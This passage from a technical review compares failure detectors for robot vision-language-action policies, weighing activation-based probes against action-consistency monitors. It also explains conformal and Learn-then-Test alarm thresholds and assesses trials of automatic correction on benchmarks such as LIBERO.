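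This loss acts on a single step of each rollout at a time, so *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* adds an intra-trajectory loss that shapes the rest of the failed rollout. It takes the step with the sharpest rise in score as the estimated onset, which is step 4 in the example. The average score from the onset onwards should then exceed the average before it by a margin m_o:

L_intra = max(0, m_o − average after onset + average before onset)

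In the example, the averages are 0.6 and 0.2, so with m_o = 0.5 the loss is 0.1.

This loss trains the detector on its own predictions, so if the sharpest rise is in the wrong place, the loss makes the mistake worse. Training therefore uses only the inter-trajectory loss for the first 50 of 300 passes through the data. The ablation shows that this precaution is necessary. The table gives balanced accuracy on LIBERO-10, averaged over seen and unseen tasks.

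| Loss | OpenVLA | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| Inter-trajectory only | 0.825 | 0.856 |
| Intra-trajectory only | 0.579 | 0.601 |
| Both | 0.843 | 0.888 |

Most of the performance comes from comparing the highest scores. The intra-trajectory loss adds 1.8 and 3.2 points, but this gain may partly be chance, since the loss's weight for π0 was only 0.005 and results varied by up to 5 points between splits.

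The estimated onsets look accurate on average. They fell at 0.417 of the rollout's length for OpenVLA and 0.470 for π0, compared with 0.401 and 0.478 for the onsets assigned by GPT-5.2. However, averages can agree even if individual estimates are too early in some rollouts and too late in others. The better evidence is that using GPT-5.2's onsets during training made little difference for OpenVLA, where balanced accuracy on unseen tasks was 0.836 with these onsets and 0.834 with the detector's own estimates. For π0, it was 0.924 and 0.892, so more precise onsets may still help.

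### Comparison with a classifier on uniform labels

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* also compares its detector with SAFE-MLP, again by balanced accuracy. VLABench is another simulated benchmark, and the last two rows of the table are results from a real xArm 6 arm.

| Policy and tasks | SAFE-MLP, seen | Hide-and-Seek, seen | SAFE-MLP, unseen | Hide-and-Seek, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.823 | 0.852 | 0.775 | 0.834 |
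| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.870 | 0.885 | 0.801 | 0.892 |
| π0.5, VLABench | 0.788 | 0.856 | 0.641 | 0.713 |
| π0.5, real cubes | 0.992 | 0.966 | 0.797 | 0.914 |
| π0.5, real kitchen | 0.784 | 0.968 | 0.878 | 0.972 |

Hide-and-Seek did better on unseen tasks in all five settings, by 6 to 12 points. However, SAFE-MLP did better on the seen cube tasks, so the results don't fully support the paper's claim that Hide-and-Seek consistently outperforms every baseline. On unseen VLABench tasks, the nearest-neighbour distance scored 0.704, almost the same as Hide-and-Seek's 0.713. The real-robot results on unseen tasks come from holding out one task at a time, with 40 rollouts each.

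Hide-and-Seek's alarms also came closer to the start of the mistake. On unseen OpenVLA tasks, its alarms came on average 2% of the rollout's length before the mistake began, while SAFE-MLP's came 27% after. These averages include only the failures each detector caught.

It is harder to say how much of the improvement comes from not labelling every step. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* tests this by giving every step the rollout's label and training with a margin loss, leaving everything else unchanged. Balanced accuracy fell by 19.4 points with OpenVLA and 18.6 with π0, to about 0.65 and 0.70. But SAFE-MLP also gives every step the rollout's label, and it averaged 0.80 and 0.84 on the same tasks, so a large part of the drop must come from combining uniform labels with this particular loss and detector. The full method's lead over SAFE-MLP, about 4 to 5 points, is a more realistic estimate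 of what the new objective adds to an existing classifier, although the two also differ in architecture.

### Do cleaner clusters improve detection?

PrObe's triplet loss directly arranges the detector's vectors into clusters, while Hide-and-Seek's contrastive losses compare scores. In t-SNE plots of 20 rollouts, PrObe's vectors for normal and error states formed more orderly groups than those of two other detectors. Yeh and colleagues take this as evidence that PrObe finds implicit patterns in the policy's features, but the plots are weak evidence about the policy because training explicitly pushed these groups apart. The plots also cannot show whether the clusters improved detection, because the detectors differed in many other ways.

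A 2026 student project at Stanford compared training objectives more directly by training a detector on six layers of a frozen VLA and changing only the losses. One loss trained the detector to predict whether the rollout would fail within the next 30 steps, another trained it to predict the time until failure, and a contrastive loss trained it to group its vectors by type of failure.

They measured the clusters with the silhouette score. For each point, this score compares a, the average distance to other points in its own cluster, with b, the average distance to the nearest other cluster:

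silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The silhouette score ranges from −1 to 1. If a point's average distance is a = 2 to the other points in its own cluster and b = 2.4 to the points in the nearest other cluster, the other cluster is 20% further away and the score is 0.17. A score slightly below zero means points are, on average, a little closer to another cluster than to their own.

| Losses | Silhouette | AUROC (weighted) | Average precision |
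|---|---|---|---|
| Failure prediction | −0.046 | 0.928 | 0.448 |
| Failure prediction and time to failure | −0.040 | 0.927 | 0.444 |
| Both, plus contrastive | 0.168 | 0.917 | 0.461 |
| Contrastive only | 0.125 | 0.440 | 0.086 |

Adding the contrastive loss raised the silhouette score from −0.040 to 0.168 but hardly changed detection. AUROC fell by 0.010 and average precision rose by 0.017, and without repeated runs neither difference means much. The last row shows a clearer result. With the contrastive loss alone, the clusters were nearly as distinct, but the detector ranked failures worse than chance. The students still chose the version with all three losses because they also needed the clusters to generate corrections to the policy's activations.

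The result makes sense because clusters help detection only if they separate normal states from error states. Here the clusters were types of failure, which the students had defined by the disturbance that caused them, such as a blurred image or noise in the robot's actions. Vectors can cluster neatly by disturbance without showing whether the policy will recover in a given rollout.

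## Whether activations beat actions as the warning signal

The classifiers described so far need the policy's activations, which are available for OpenVLA, π0 and GR00T because their weights are public. But a company that sells a policy as a remote service may return only the actions. A monitor that uses only actions works in both cases, though it may give less warning than one that uses activations. Two papers from 2026 reach opposite conclusions about whether it does.

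### Disagreement between successive plans

Most action-based monitors measure action consistency. A robot often executes only part of an action chunk before the policy computes the next one, so successive chunks usually overlap in time. The monitor's score is how much the two chunks differ on the time steps they share.

Suppose each chunk contains four movements to the right, in centimetres, and the robot executes two before planning again. The old chunk was 2, 2, 2, 1, so its plan for steps 3 and 4 was 2 and 1.

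| New chunk, steps 3 to 6 | Differences on steps 3 and 4 | Mean squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 1, 0 | 0 and 1 | (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 |
| −3, −4, 0, 0 | 5 and 5 | (25 + 25)/2 = 25 |

In the second row, the arm was about to continue to the right but now turns back. The first row would look the same whether the arm was approaching the correct pot or the wrong one.

A single pair of chunks can also differ by chance. If demonstrators passed an obstacle on the left about as often as on the right, the policy may sample a left-hand plan at one step and a right-hand one at the next. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduces STAC, a detector designed to avoid this problem. STAC samples many chunks at each planning step and measures the statistical distance between the sets from consecutive planning steps, over the timesteps both sets cover.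 The distance is near zero if both sets contain the same mix of left-hand and right-hand plans. STAC adds up these distances over the rollout, so slight jitter that lasts long enough also triggers an alarm.

Agia and colleagues tested STAC on small policies, each trained for one task. In a simulated task, two mobile robots had to close a box, and changing the box's dimensions lowered their success rate from 91% to 41%. With the changed boxes, STAC caught 99% of failures and raised a false alarm on 7% of successes. A novelty score on the policy's own image embeddings raised an alarm on every rollout, successful or not. This result favours actions over novelty scores, though not necessarily over a classifier trained on failures.

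*SAFE* made that comparison on VLAs. The original STAC experiments used 256 samples per step, which is too slow for a large model, so *SAFE* used ten. Even with ten samples, π0-FAST took 2.21 times as long. *SAFE* also tested STAC-Single, which compares one chunk with the next, as in the example above. Neither version works with the original OpenVLA, because it outputs one action at a time. The table gives AUROC over whole rollouts on unseen tasks.

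| | STAC, 10 samples | STAC-Single | SAFE-MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.853 | 0.812 | 0.804 |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.479 | 0.694 | 0.733 |
| π0 reproduction, SimplerEnv | 0.622 | 0.704 | 0.848 |

STAC beat every other detector on π0-FAST, whose movements become unstable when it fails, but it was slightly worse than chance on π0. STAC-Single was more reliable, perhaps because STAC's ten samples are too few to describe a distribution over long chunks. SAFE-MLP had the highest average of the three, 0.80 against 0.74 for STAC-Single, but most of that lead came from SimplerEnv.

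### The case for using only actions

*ActProbe*, from June 2026, trains a small network on two numbers from a single pass of the policy. The first is the mean squared difference calculated in the example, and the second is the magnitude of the new chunk, which is the square root of the sum of its squared actions. The magnitude is √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3 for the steady plan and √(9 + 16) = 5 for the reversal. A large magnitude can indicate the oversized corrections that often come before a failure. OpenVLA has no overlapping chunks, so the detector compares each of its actions with the previous one.

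The network has about 24,000 parameters and includes an LSTM, so it can respond to gradual changes as well as sudden ones. It also receives the fraction of the time limit that has passed, and an embedding of the written instruction sets the LSTM's initial memory. Training labels every step with the outcome of its rollout, as *SAFE* does.

*ActProbe* argues that activations mix the scene's appearance with the policy's behaviour, and that a small probe cannot separate the two. Such a probe would do well on the training tasks but badly on new ones. The next table gives AUROC on unseen tasks, computed from only the first quarter of each rollout. RoboCasa is a simulated benchmark of household tasks.

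| | ActProbe | STAC-Single | SAFE-MLP | SAFE-LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, LIBERO | 0.714 | 0.652 | 0.589 | 0.592 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.738 | – | 0.679 | 0.559 |
| GR00T, RoboCasa | 0.763 | 0.738 | 0.615 | 0.613 |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | 0.738 | 0.660 | 0.710 | 0.731 |

ActProbe leads SAFE-MLP by 0.09 on average here, but by only about 0.01 on seen tasks, which fits the argument. *ActProbe* also reports an average improvement of 12.7% over earlier detectors in the trade-off between accuracy and alarm time.

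Another experiment supports the same conclusion. When the researchers added the position and velocity of the robot's hand to the detector's inputs, AUROC on unseen tasks fell from 0.730 to 0.626 with OpenVLA and from 0.733 to 0.689 with GR00T, but stayed the same with π0. The extra inputs made less difference on seen tasks. The hand's position depends on where the objects are, so a detector can overfit to the layout of its training tasks even if it doesn't use activations.

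The evidence that the two action signals suffice is weaker. On five RoboCasa task categories with GR00T, ActProbe averaged 0.768 with the instruction and 0.673 without it, compared with 0.657 for SAFE-MLP. Most of its lead over SAFE-MLP in this test therefore depended on the instruction. Giving ActProbe the instruction from an unrelated category lowered its score on coffee tasks from 0.823 to 0.400, which is worse than chance.

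The results on a real robot are also less impressive than the ranking suggests. Of 24 attempts to pick up a pear or a milk carton, ActProbe judged 11 correctly, SAFE-MLP 5 and STAC-Single 1. At least one of two trivial strategies, always raising an alarm or never raising one, would have been right on 12 or more. None of the detectors was useful in this test, though it was a hard one because all three had been trained only in simulation.

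An action-based detector has the advantage that it can be used on another policy, while a probe on activations fits only one network. Without retraining, an ActProbe detector trained on GR00T reached an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.70 on π0.5, depending on the type of task.

### The opposite ranking

Podolinsky and colleagues compared both kinds of detector with their own probe, VLA-TuG, using the early-detection measure above. Random alarms would score about 20 on this measure. Each cell gives the result on seen tasks, then on unseen tasks. The rows for new tasks, combinations and skills come from GR00T on LIBERO-X.

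| | VLA-TuG | SAFE-LSTM | SAFE-MLP | Mahalanobis distance | STAC | ActProbe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, π0.5 | 75.1 / 47.9 | 75.5 / 34.9 | 74.1 / 39.9 | 85.7 / 40.2 | 33.8 / 36.4 | 39.3 / 26.7 |
| LIBERO-10, GR00T | 70.5 / 47.4 | 74.1 / 51.2 | 62.9 / 39.2 | 70.7 / 29.2 | 24.2 / 17.5 | 32.4 / 30.1 |
| New tasks | 67.9 / 40.2 | 64.6 / 40.4 | 59.3 / 42.3 | 69.6 / 30.6 | 21.0 / 28.0 | 12.6 / 22.7 |
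| New combinations | 67.0 / 47.0 | 64.7 / 41.2 | 53.7 / 46.2 | 64.4 / 22.3 | 25.6 / 28.7 | 11.9 / 13.9 |
| New skills | 67.8 / 39.0 | 62.5 / 30.1 | 56.8 / 23.5 | 71.2 / 15.9 | 24.6 / 21.5 | 20.3 / 13.6 |
| Real arm | 47.6 / 25.8 | 44.5 / 25.1 | 40.1 / 20.2 | 43.0 / 19.6 | – | – |

VLA-TuG has the best result on unseen tasks in four of the six settings. Its lead is clearest on new skills, but it is under one point on new combinations and on the real arm. SAFE-LSTM beats it on LIBERO-10 with GR00T.

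The table supports half of *ActProbe*'s argument. Every detector that uses activations gets much worse on unseen tasks. For example, the Mahalanobis distance drops from 85.7 to 40.2 on LIBERO-10 with π0.5. STAC, which has no trained parameters, does not consistently get worse. But the activation-based classifiers start so far ahead that SAFE-LSTM still beats ActProbe in all five unseen settings where both have results. On new combinations, SAFE-LSTM scores 41.2 and ActProbe 13.9. ActProbe is also below chance on the seen tasks of LIBERO-X's first two splits, so poor transfer cannot explain its low scores there.

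### Why the two comparisons disagree

The disagreement comes partly from different definitions of "early". *ActProbe* measures time relative to the length of the rollout, while Podolinsky and colleagues measure it relative to the mistake. On LIBERO-X, where the time limit was 60 seconds, a robot that went for the wrong object typically did so after about 6 seconds. If such a rollout runs to the limit, *ActProbe* counts an alarm at 10 seconds as early because it falls within the first quarter, but Podolinsky and colleagues count it as late because it comes about four seconds after the mistake.

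The first-quarter measure may also reward a detector for tracking time. If the quarter is based on each rollout's own length, it lasts 5 seconds in a 20-second success and 15 seconds in a failure that runs to the 60-second limit. A score that rises with time would then be higher for the failure. This could help ActProbe, which receives the elapsed time as an input, but it would also help SAFE-MLP, whose score is a running total.

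Timing can change the scores substantially. When Podolinsky and colleagues moved every onset two seconds later, STAC's score on unseen LIBERO-10 tasks with π0.5 rose from 36.4 to 53.2, just behind VLA-TuG's 55.4 and well ahead of SAFE-MLP's 43.9. ActProbe's rose from 26.6 to 37.2. Many of STAC's and ActProbe's alarms therefore came just after the mistake, which is consistent with Agia and colleagues' description of STAC as detecting failures as they occur, not before. But on the new combinations of LIBERO-X, the same shift raised ActProbe's score only from 13.9 to 18.8, so timing explains little of the gap there.

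The two papers also share no combination of policy and benchmark. Both use LIBERO-10, but *ActProbe* tests π0 and OpenVLA on it, while Podolinsky and colleagues test π0.5 and GR00T and block the camera in half the rollouts. Both papers test GR00T, but on different benchmarks.

Each team also had to run the other detectors itself, and each found its own detector best overall. *ActProbe* used SAFE's released code with default settings. Podolinsky and colleagues used validation rollouts to choose among 12 configurations for each SAFE detector, which may have improved SAFE's results in their comparison. They trained ActProbe with the recipe from its public code, but the recipe's settings may have suited LIBERO-X less well than the benchmarks ActProbe's designers used. Separating these explanations would require testing both detectors on the same rollouts and scoring them with both measures.

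### Erratic motion and smooth mistakes

The type of failure probably explains more of the gap on LIBERO-X. There, the robot acted on the wrong object in 37.0% of failures and took the right object to the wrong place in another 12.3%. The robot can make either mistake while moving steadily. On LIBERO-10, these two types made up only 14% of failures with π0.5 and 11% with GR00T, and ActProbe did better there than on LIBERO-X. Podolinsky and colleagues do not report detection rates for each type of failure, so this explanation is untested on their data.

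Agia and colleagues tested it more directly. They distinguish erratic failures, in which the policy keeps changing its plan, from failures in which it moves consistently but makes no progress. STAC caught 99% of failures in the box task, most of them erratic, but only 44% in tests where the policy usually failed consistently. FailureSpot's action-based score probably did so badly on π0 for the same reason. ActProbe's second signal might catch an arm that has stopped moving, because the arm's action chunks would be unusually small, but it doesn't directly show that a smooth movement is heading for the wrong pot.

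A monitor must relate the movement to the instruction and the objects on the table to recognise that mistake. Activations are useful for this because the policy's backbone processes both the instruction and the objects, although the same mixture of scene and behaviour makes activations transfer badly. However, a probe may instead learn only which scenes and instructions the policy tends to fail on.

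Access to a policy's activations is therefore most useful when a general-purpose robot must choose among several objects and follow varied instructions. If the main danger is jerky movement or a collision, STAC-Single is a sensible first choice even when the weights are available, because it needs no failed rollouts and almost no computation.

Operators of closed models can partly replace the missing activations with camera images. Agia and colleagues combined STAC with a vision-language model that checks the video for progress. In the tests with mostly consistent failures, this raised the share of failures caught from 44% to 93%, while the false-positive rate rose by 7%. But GPT-4o took an average of 14 seconds per query, which is too slow to stop a hand about to knock over a glass. A developer could also run a probe on its own servers and return a failure score with each action chunk, without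 giving customers the activations.

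## Setting the alarm threshold and responding to an alarm

Whether a detector uses activations or actions, it needs a threshold score above which the robot reacts. AUROC measures performance across all thresholds, but a working robot needs a single threshold, chosen before the outcome of the next attempt is known.

### A percentile of successful runs

The simplest method is to record the highest score in each of several successful rollouts and set the threshold near the top of those scores. Suppose the highest scores in ten successful rollouts were 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.70, and the operator accepts false alarms on 10% of successful runs. Nine of the ten scores are at or below 0.60, so the operator could set the threshold at 0.60, the 90th percentile.

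A threshold of 0.60 is too low. If the next successful rollout resembles these ten, its highest score is equally likely to fall below all ten of their highest scores, in any of the nine gaps between them, or above them all. Two of these 11 positions are above 0.60, so the chance of a false alarm is 2/11, or about 18%.

Conformal prediction corrects this by counting the new rollout along with the old ones. With n successful calibration rollouts and an accepted false-positive rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest of their highest scores, where

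k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

In the example, k = 11 × 0.9 = 9.9, which rounds up to 10. The threshold is therefore 0.70, and the chance of a false alarm falls to 1/11, or 9%. For α = 5%, k would be 11, but the list has only ten values, so the rule gives no usable threshold. A 5% limit needs at least 19 successful rollouts. Podolinsky and colleagues had only 12 to 14 successful rollouts for calibration on their real robot, so they could not set a limit below about 7%.

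### A threshold that changes over time

A constant threshold works badly for a score whose normal range changes during the rollout, such as SAFE-MLP's running total. *SAFE* therefore uses functional conformal prediction, which draws a band around the scores of successful rollouts and raises an alarm when a new score rises above it:

threshold at step t = μ_t + h_t

Here μ_t is the average score of successful rollouts at step t, and h_t is the width of the band above it. The band has no lower limit because an unusually low score should not trigger an alarm.

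In a simplified version, h_t is q times the typical spread of scores at step t. The averages and spreads come from one group of successful rollouts, and q comes from a separate group. Each rollout in the separate group is assigned the largest number of spreads by which its score exceeded the average at any step. If nine rollouts have values of 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 1.5 and 2.4, and α is 20%, then k = 10 × 0.8 = 8, and q is the eighth-smallest value, 1.5.

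| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of successful rollouts | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Typical spread | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Scores of one calibration rollout | 0.25 | 0.90 | 1.20 |
| Its distance above average, in spreads | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Threshold (average + 1.5 spreads) | 0.35 | 0.90 | 1.60 |
| Scores of a new rollout | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.30 |

The new rollout triggers an alarm at step 2, where its score of 1.00 exceeds the threshold of 0.90. A constant threshold of 1.60, high enough for step 3, would not have triggered an alarm at step 2.

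The limit α applies to the whole rollout because the calculation uses each rollout's largest deviation. A new successful rollout therefore has at most a 20% chance of triggering any alarm, however many steps it has.

### What the guarantee leaves out

This guarantee does not cover missed failures, because the calibration uses only successful rollouts. A detector that always outputs zero would never raise an alarm, so it would satisfy any false-alarm limit α but miss every failure.

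According to *SAFE*, a score outside the band allows one to declare a failure "with nominal confidence 1 − α". If α is 10%, the resulting 90% is the share of successful rollouts that stay inside the band. It is not the probability that an alarm is correct, which also depends on how often the policy fails.

The guarantee also assumes that new rollouts are exchangeable with the calibration rollouts, meaning that every ordering of the combined rollouts is equally likely. This assumption is reasonable for another attempt at the same tasks under the same conditions. It doesn't hold when a robot calibrated on pots and mugs has to open a drawer, because normal scores for the drawer may be higher throughout.

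*SAFE* tested this by calibrating on seen tasks and counting false alarms on unseen ones. The false-positive rate stayed close to α with OpenVLA on LIBERO and with the π0 reproduction in SimplerEnv, but exceeded α in the other three setups, including the real arm. None of the baseline detectors consistently stayed within α either. *SAFE* also used the calibration rollouts to choose the detector's settings, which may have made the thresholds slightly too low even for seen tasks.

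Recalibrating on successful rollouts of the new task would restore the guarantee, but someone has to collect those rollouts first, as with Xu and colleagues' crumpled towel.

### Limiting missed failures as well

Podolinsky and colleagues argue that missed failures matter more than false alarms when a single failure could injure someone. They set VLA-TuG's threshold with Learn-then-Test, a general statistical method that can enforce several limits at once. The operator chooses a maximum false-positive rate α and a minimum early-detection rate β, the share of failures with an alarm at or before the onset. Any threshold the method returns should satisfy

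P(false-positive rate ≤ α and early-detection rate ≥ β) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is the accepted risk that the calibration data mislead. Podolinsky and colleagues set δ to 10%.

The method treats each candidate threshold as unacceptable until the calibration data show otherwise. It counts the false alarms on successful rollouts and the early alarms on failed ones. It then calculates how likely such good counts would be if the true false-positive rate were exactly α, and does the same for β. It accepts the threshold if both probabilities are small enough.

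With 181 candidates, an unacceptable one could easily pass by chance. The procedure therefore starts at 40 points along the list and tests increasingly high thresholds from each until one fails. It divides the 10% risk equally among these 40 searches, so each probability must be at most 0.25%. Among the accepted thresholds, it picks the one with the highest early-detection rate on the calibration data.

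Suppose the calibration set has 80 successes and 100 failures, close to the sizes that Podolinsky and colleagues used, and the targets are α = 20% and β = 35%. Based on binomial probabilities, a threshold may cause at most 6 false alarms among the 80 successes (7.5%) and must give early alarms for at least 50 of the 100 failures. These requirements are much stricter than the targets because a threshold could look good by chance on a small sample.

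If no candidate meets both requirements, the method abstains, which means it returns no threshold. This can happen because the detector is too weak for the targets or because there are too few calibration rollouts to prove that it meets them. For α = 10%, the same 80 successes would allow only one false alarm. In the experiments with GR00T on LIBERO-X, the method certified none of the 14 runs at this limit. (A run here means one split of the data, with its own trained probe.)

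At the other limits, the method abstained on 4 to 7 of the 14 runs. Podolinsky and colleagues chose each detection target as the highest one that the method could certify in at least half the runs, so it could not abstain on more than seven. Higher targets would have led to more abstentions. On seen tasks, both targets held in every certified run. The table shows the results on unseen tasks.

| Limit on false alarms | Early-detection target | Certified runs | False-alarm limit held | Detection target held | Average false-positive rate |
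|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 71% | 9.8% |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 71% | 57% | 15.5% |
| 25% | 35% | 8 of 14 | 75% | 75% | 22.7% |
| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 57% | 24.5% |
| 40% | 55% | 10 of 14 | 60% | 80% | 43.3% |
| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 40% | 90% | 59.2% |

The false-alarm limit held in 40% to 86% of certified runs, although the formal guarantee does not apply to new tasks. These percentages are rough because 86% is six runs out of seven and several runs shared the same unseen tasks. The certified targets are also modest, since a robot that interrupts up to one in five successful runs would be certified to catch only 35% of failures in time.

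Podolinsky and colleagues compare these results with ordinary conformal thresholds on the same probe, which stayed within the false-alarm limit in only 57% to 71% of runs on seen tasks. On unseen tasks, they did so in at most 21% of runs for limits of 15% or more. The comparison makes Learn-then-Test look better than it is, because the conformal guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, while Learn-then-Test has to meet the limit with 90% probability and so sets a higher threshold. With 80 calibration successes and α = 20%, a conformal threshold's true false-positive rate would typically be between 15% and 24%, and it would exceed 20% almost half the time.

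An operator can also raise the threshold by choosing a stricter conformal limit. The next table compares the two methods' average rates at different limits.

| | False alarms, seen | Early detection, seen | False alarms, unseen | Early detection, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn-then-Test, 20% limit | 10.4% | 58.1% | 15.5% | 37.0% |
| Conformal, 10% limit | 9.3% | 53.4% | 15.6% | 35.3% |

The two rows are almost the same, even though the Learn-then-Test figures include only the seven certified runs and the conformal figures include all 14. Learn-then-Test provides a stated safety margin, a limit on missed failures and a warning when the data cannot support the targets, but it doesn't make the detector more accurate or better at handling new tasks.

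However, this method needs labelled failures for calibration, while conformal prediction needs only successes. Each run was calibrated on between 92 and 120 failed rollouts. The detection guarantee also depends on the onset labels, which came from a vision-language model. If the model places an onset too late, alarms raised between the mistake and the labelled onset will count as early.

### When an alarm is probably false

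An operator who sees an alarm wants to know how likely the rollout is to fail. Let π be the share of all rollouts that fail. If the detector catches at least a share β of the failures, correct alarms make up at least πβ of all rollouts. Successful rollouts make up 1 − π, and at most a share α of them trigger an alarm, so false alarms make up at most (1 − π)α. Dividing the correct alarms by all alarms gives

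P(failure | alarm) ≥ πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α)

Podolinsky and colleagues derive this bound from Bayes' rule. It requires a limit on missed failures, which functional conformal prediction alone can't provide. The table shows the bound applied to 1,000 rollouts with β = 0.6 and α = 0.1.

| Share of rollouts that fail | Correct alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 300 | 50 | 0.86 |
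| 20% | 120 | 80 | 0.60 |
| 5% | 30 | 95 | 0.24 |

The detector is equally good in all three rows, but when the policy fails in only 5% of rollouts, three out of four alarms are false.

The LIBERO-X experiments were closest to the first row. About 58% of the calibration rollouts were failures, and the bound ranged from 58% to 71%. It was lowest when the limit and the detection target were both 15%. When α equals β, the bound equals π, so this certificate guarantees no higher share of correct alarms than raising alarms at random would give. In practice, 86% of the detector's alarms on unseen tasks were correct.

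The same detector would be far less useful with a reliable policy. On unseen tasks, with the 20% limit, it raised false alarms on 15.5% of successful rollouts and caught 37.0% of failures early. If those rates stayed the same but only 5% of rollouts failed, about one alarm in nine would be correct, counting only early detections.

As a policy improves, its monitor therefore needs a stricter threshold. If 5% of rollouts fail and β is 0.6, α can be at most about 3% for at least half the alarms to be correct. Ordinary conformal prediction needs at least 33 successful rollouts to set a 3% limit. Learn-then-Test, with the settings above, would need about 200 successful rollouts with no false alarms. A stricter threshold also misses more failures, so β may fall below 0.6.

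The operator also has to update the estimated failure rate, π. Podolinsky and colleagues estimated it from the calibration data, but the true rate was quite different on some unseen skills. They suggest using a moving average over recent rollouts. But if every alarm stops the robot, nobody observes how the stopped rollouts would have ended. To keep the estimate accurate, the operator would have to let some rollouts continue after an alarm.

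### Stop, hand over, retry or correct

The right threshold also depends on what the robot does after an alarm. *SAFE* assumes that it either aborts the task or lets a human take over. Stopping doesn't require diagnosing the error, and a probe can trigger it in time. On LIBERO-X, GR00T computed a new action chunk every 0.4 seconds, and VLA-TuG's score took about 0.1 milliseconds, so a controller could cancel a chunk before the arm moved. But stopping on a false alarm leaves the task unfinished, and an arm that freezes while holding a pot over the edge of the table may not be safe.

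Handing over to a human saves more tasks if someone is available. With the detector from the table, a robot that makes 200 attempts a day and fails in 5% of them would call its operator about 25 times, and 19 of those calls would be unnecessary. An operator may stop responding if most calls are false alarms.

An automatic response, such as returning to a safe position and trying again, avoids this cost but can spoil attempts that would have succeeded. If r is the share of correctly flagged failures that the response rescues, and d is the share of wrongly interrupted successes that it spoils, the success rate changes by

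πβr − (1 − π)αd

If the same detector triggers a response that rescues half the failures it is applied to, a policy that fails 5% of the time gains 15 successes per 1,000 rollouts. But the response also interrupts 95 rollouts that would have succeeded, so it does net harm if it spoils more than 16% of them. A policy that fails half the time gains 150 successes, and the response interrupts only 50 rollouts that would have succeeded, so it helps even if it spoils all 50. A response that helps a weak policy in a trial can therefore harm a good one.

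### Trials of automatic correction

Yeh and colleagues tested an automatic response in simulation. Their DCT policy had to press a button in 18 new environments. They chose this task because errors were likely and correctable. When a detector's score reached 0.9, the policy paused, the arm moved to a point above the centre of the table, and the policy continued from there. Each success rate is based on 360 attempts, 20 per environment.

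| | Success rate | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 80.56% | 290 |
| Correction triggered by PrObe | 82.22% | 296 |
| Correction triggered by TaskEmbED | 80.56% | 290 |
| Correction triggered by LSTMED | 80.28% | 289 |
| Correction triggered by DCTED | 71.67% | 258 |

PrObe was the only detector that raised the success rate, adding six successes in 360 attempts, a gain of 1.7 percentage points. If the two sets of 360 attempts were independent, chance would typically produce a difference of about 3 points, so this gain may not be real. Success rates also varied by about 10 points between environments, but that spread reflects how much the environments differed in difficulty and doesn't measure the uncertainty of the gain. Yeh and colleagues call the gain minor and explain that the correction gives the policy no precise guidance in an unfamiliar environment.

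The loss of 32 successes with DCTED is better evidence, and it shows that a badly timed correction can do harm. DCTED's AUROC on this task and policy was 0.73, close to PrObe's 0.75, so one detector can separate failures from successes almost as well as another and still be a much worse trigger. One likely reason is the shared threshold of 0.9, which can give very different false-positive rates in different detectors. Calibrating each detector to the same false-positive rate would have made the comparison fairer.

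VLA-TuG's correction is more specific. In one simulated example, the robot should put a bowl into the left compartment of a drainer but heads for the right compartment. The probe raises an alarm, the policy pauses, and a hand-written rule moves the gripper to the left before the policy resumes and succeeds. On the real arm, a similar correction helped the gripper grasp a mushroom that it would otherwise have missed. VLA-TuG also predicts the type of failure, which could help an operator decide whether to stop, retry or hand over control. However, Podolinsky and colleagues show selected rollouts and do not report success rates with and without the correction. They describe it as a heuristic that they did not evaluate, although they state in the abstract that it improves task success.

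The Stanford student project that compared training losses also included a controlled test of intervention. When its detector raised an alarm, a second network added a small correction to the activations in the policy's action expert. The system used two thresholds so that corrections wouldn't switch on and off with every fluctuation in the risk score. They began when the score reached the higher threshold and ended only after the score had stayed below the lower one for several steps.

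The students compared success rates on LIBERO tasks with and without this system. When they added noise to the robot's actions, the system raised the success rate by up to 50 percentage points on a single task, but the typical gain was smaller. The system didn't help when they blurred the images or moved the camera. They explained that these disturbances damage the policy's representation of the scene before it reaches the action expert, so a correction there comes too late. They concluded that the system's main weakness was deciding when to intervene, not detecting risk or generating corrections.

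Comparing a policy with and without probe-triggered corrections does not show how much the probe itself helps, because the correction might help at any time. For example, moving a robot arm back above the table could free it from a bad position whether or not the probe had detected a problem. A more informative trial would add a third condition, with the same starting states, that applies the same correction equally often but at random times. If the probe-triggered corrections did not lead to more successes than the random ones, the probe's timing would not be improving the results.

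## Checking that the probe reads errors and not time, task or image changes

A probe can have a high AUROC and a calibrated threshold without detecting any mistakes. Failed rollouts often last longer than successful ones, some tasks fail more often than others, and researchers sometimes cause failures by disturbing the camera image. A probe that relies on one of these differences can predict failure in the recordings used to test it, but it won't detect a gripper missing a handle in an otherwise ordinary attempt. Time, task and image changes therefore each need a separate check.

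### Rollout length

LIBERO ends a rollout as soon as the robot completes the task but lets a failing one run to the time limit. Suppose a probe outputs 0.1 at every step, whatever the robot does, and the monitor adds up these outputs, as SAFE-MLP does. A success that takes 13 steps ends with a score of 1.3, and a failure that takes 28 steps ends with 2.8. The scores separate the two outcomes perfectly, although they measure only how long each rollout ran.

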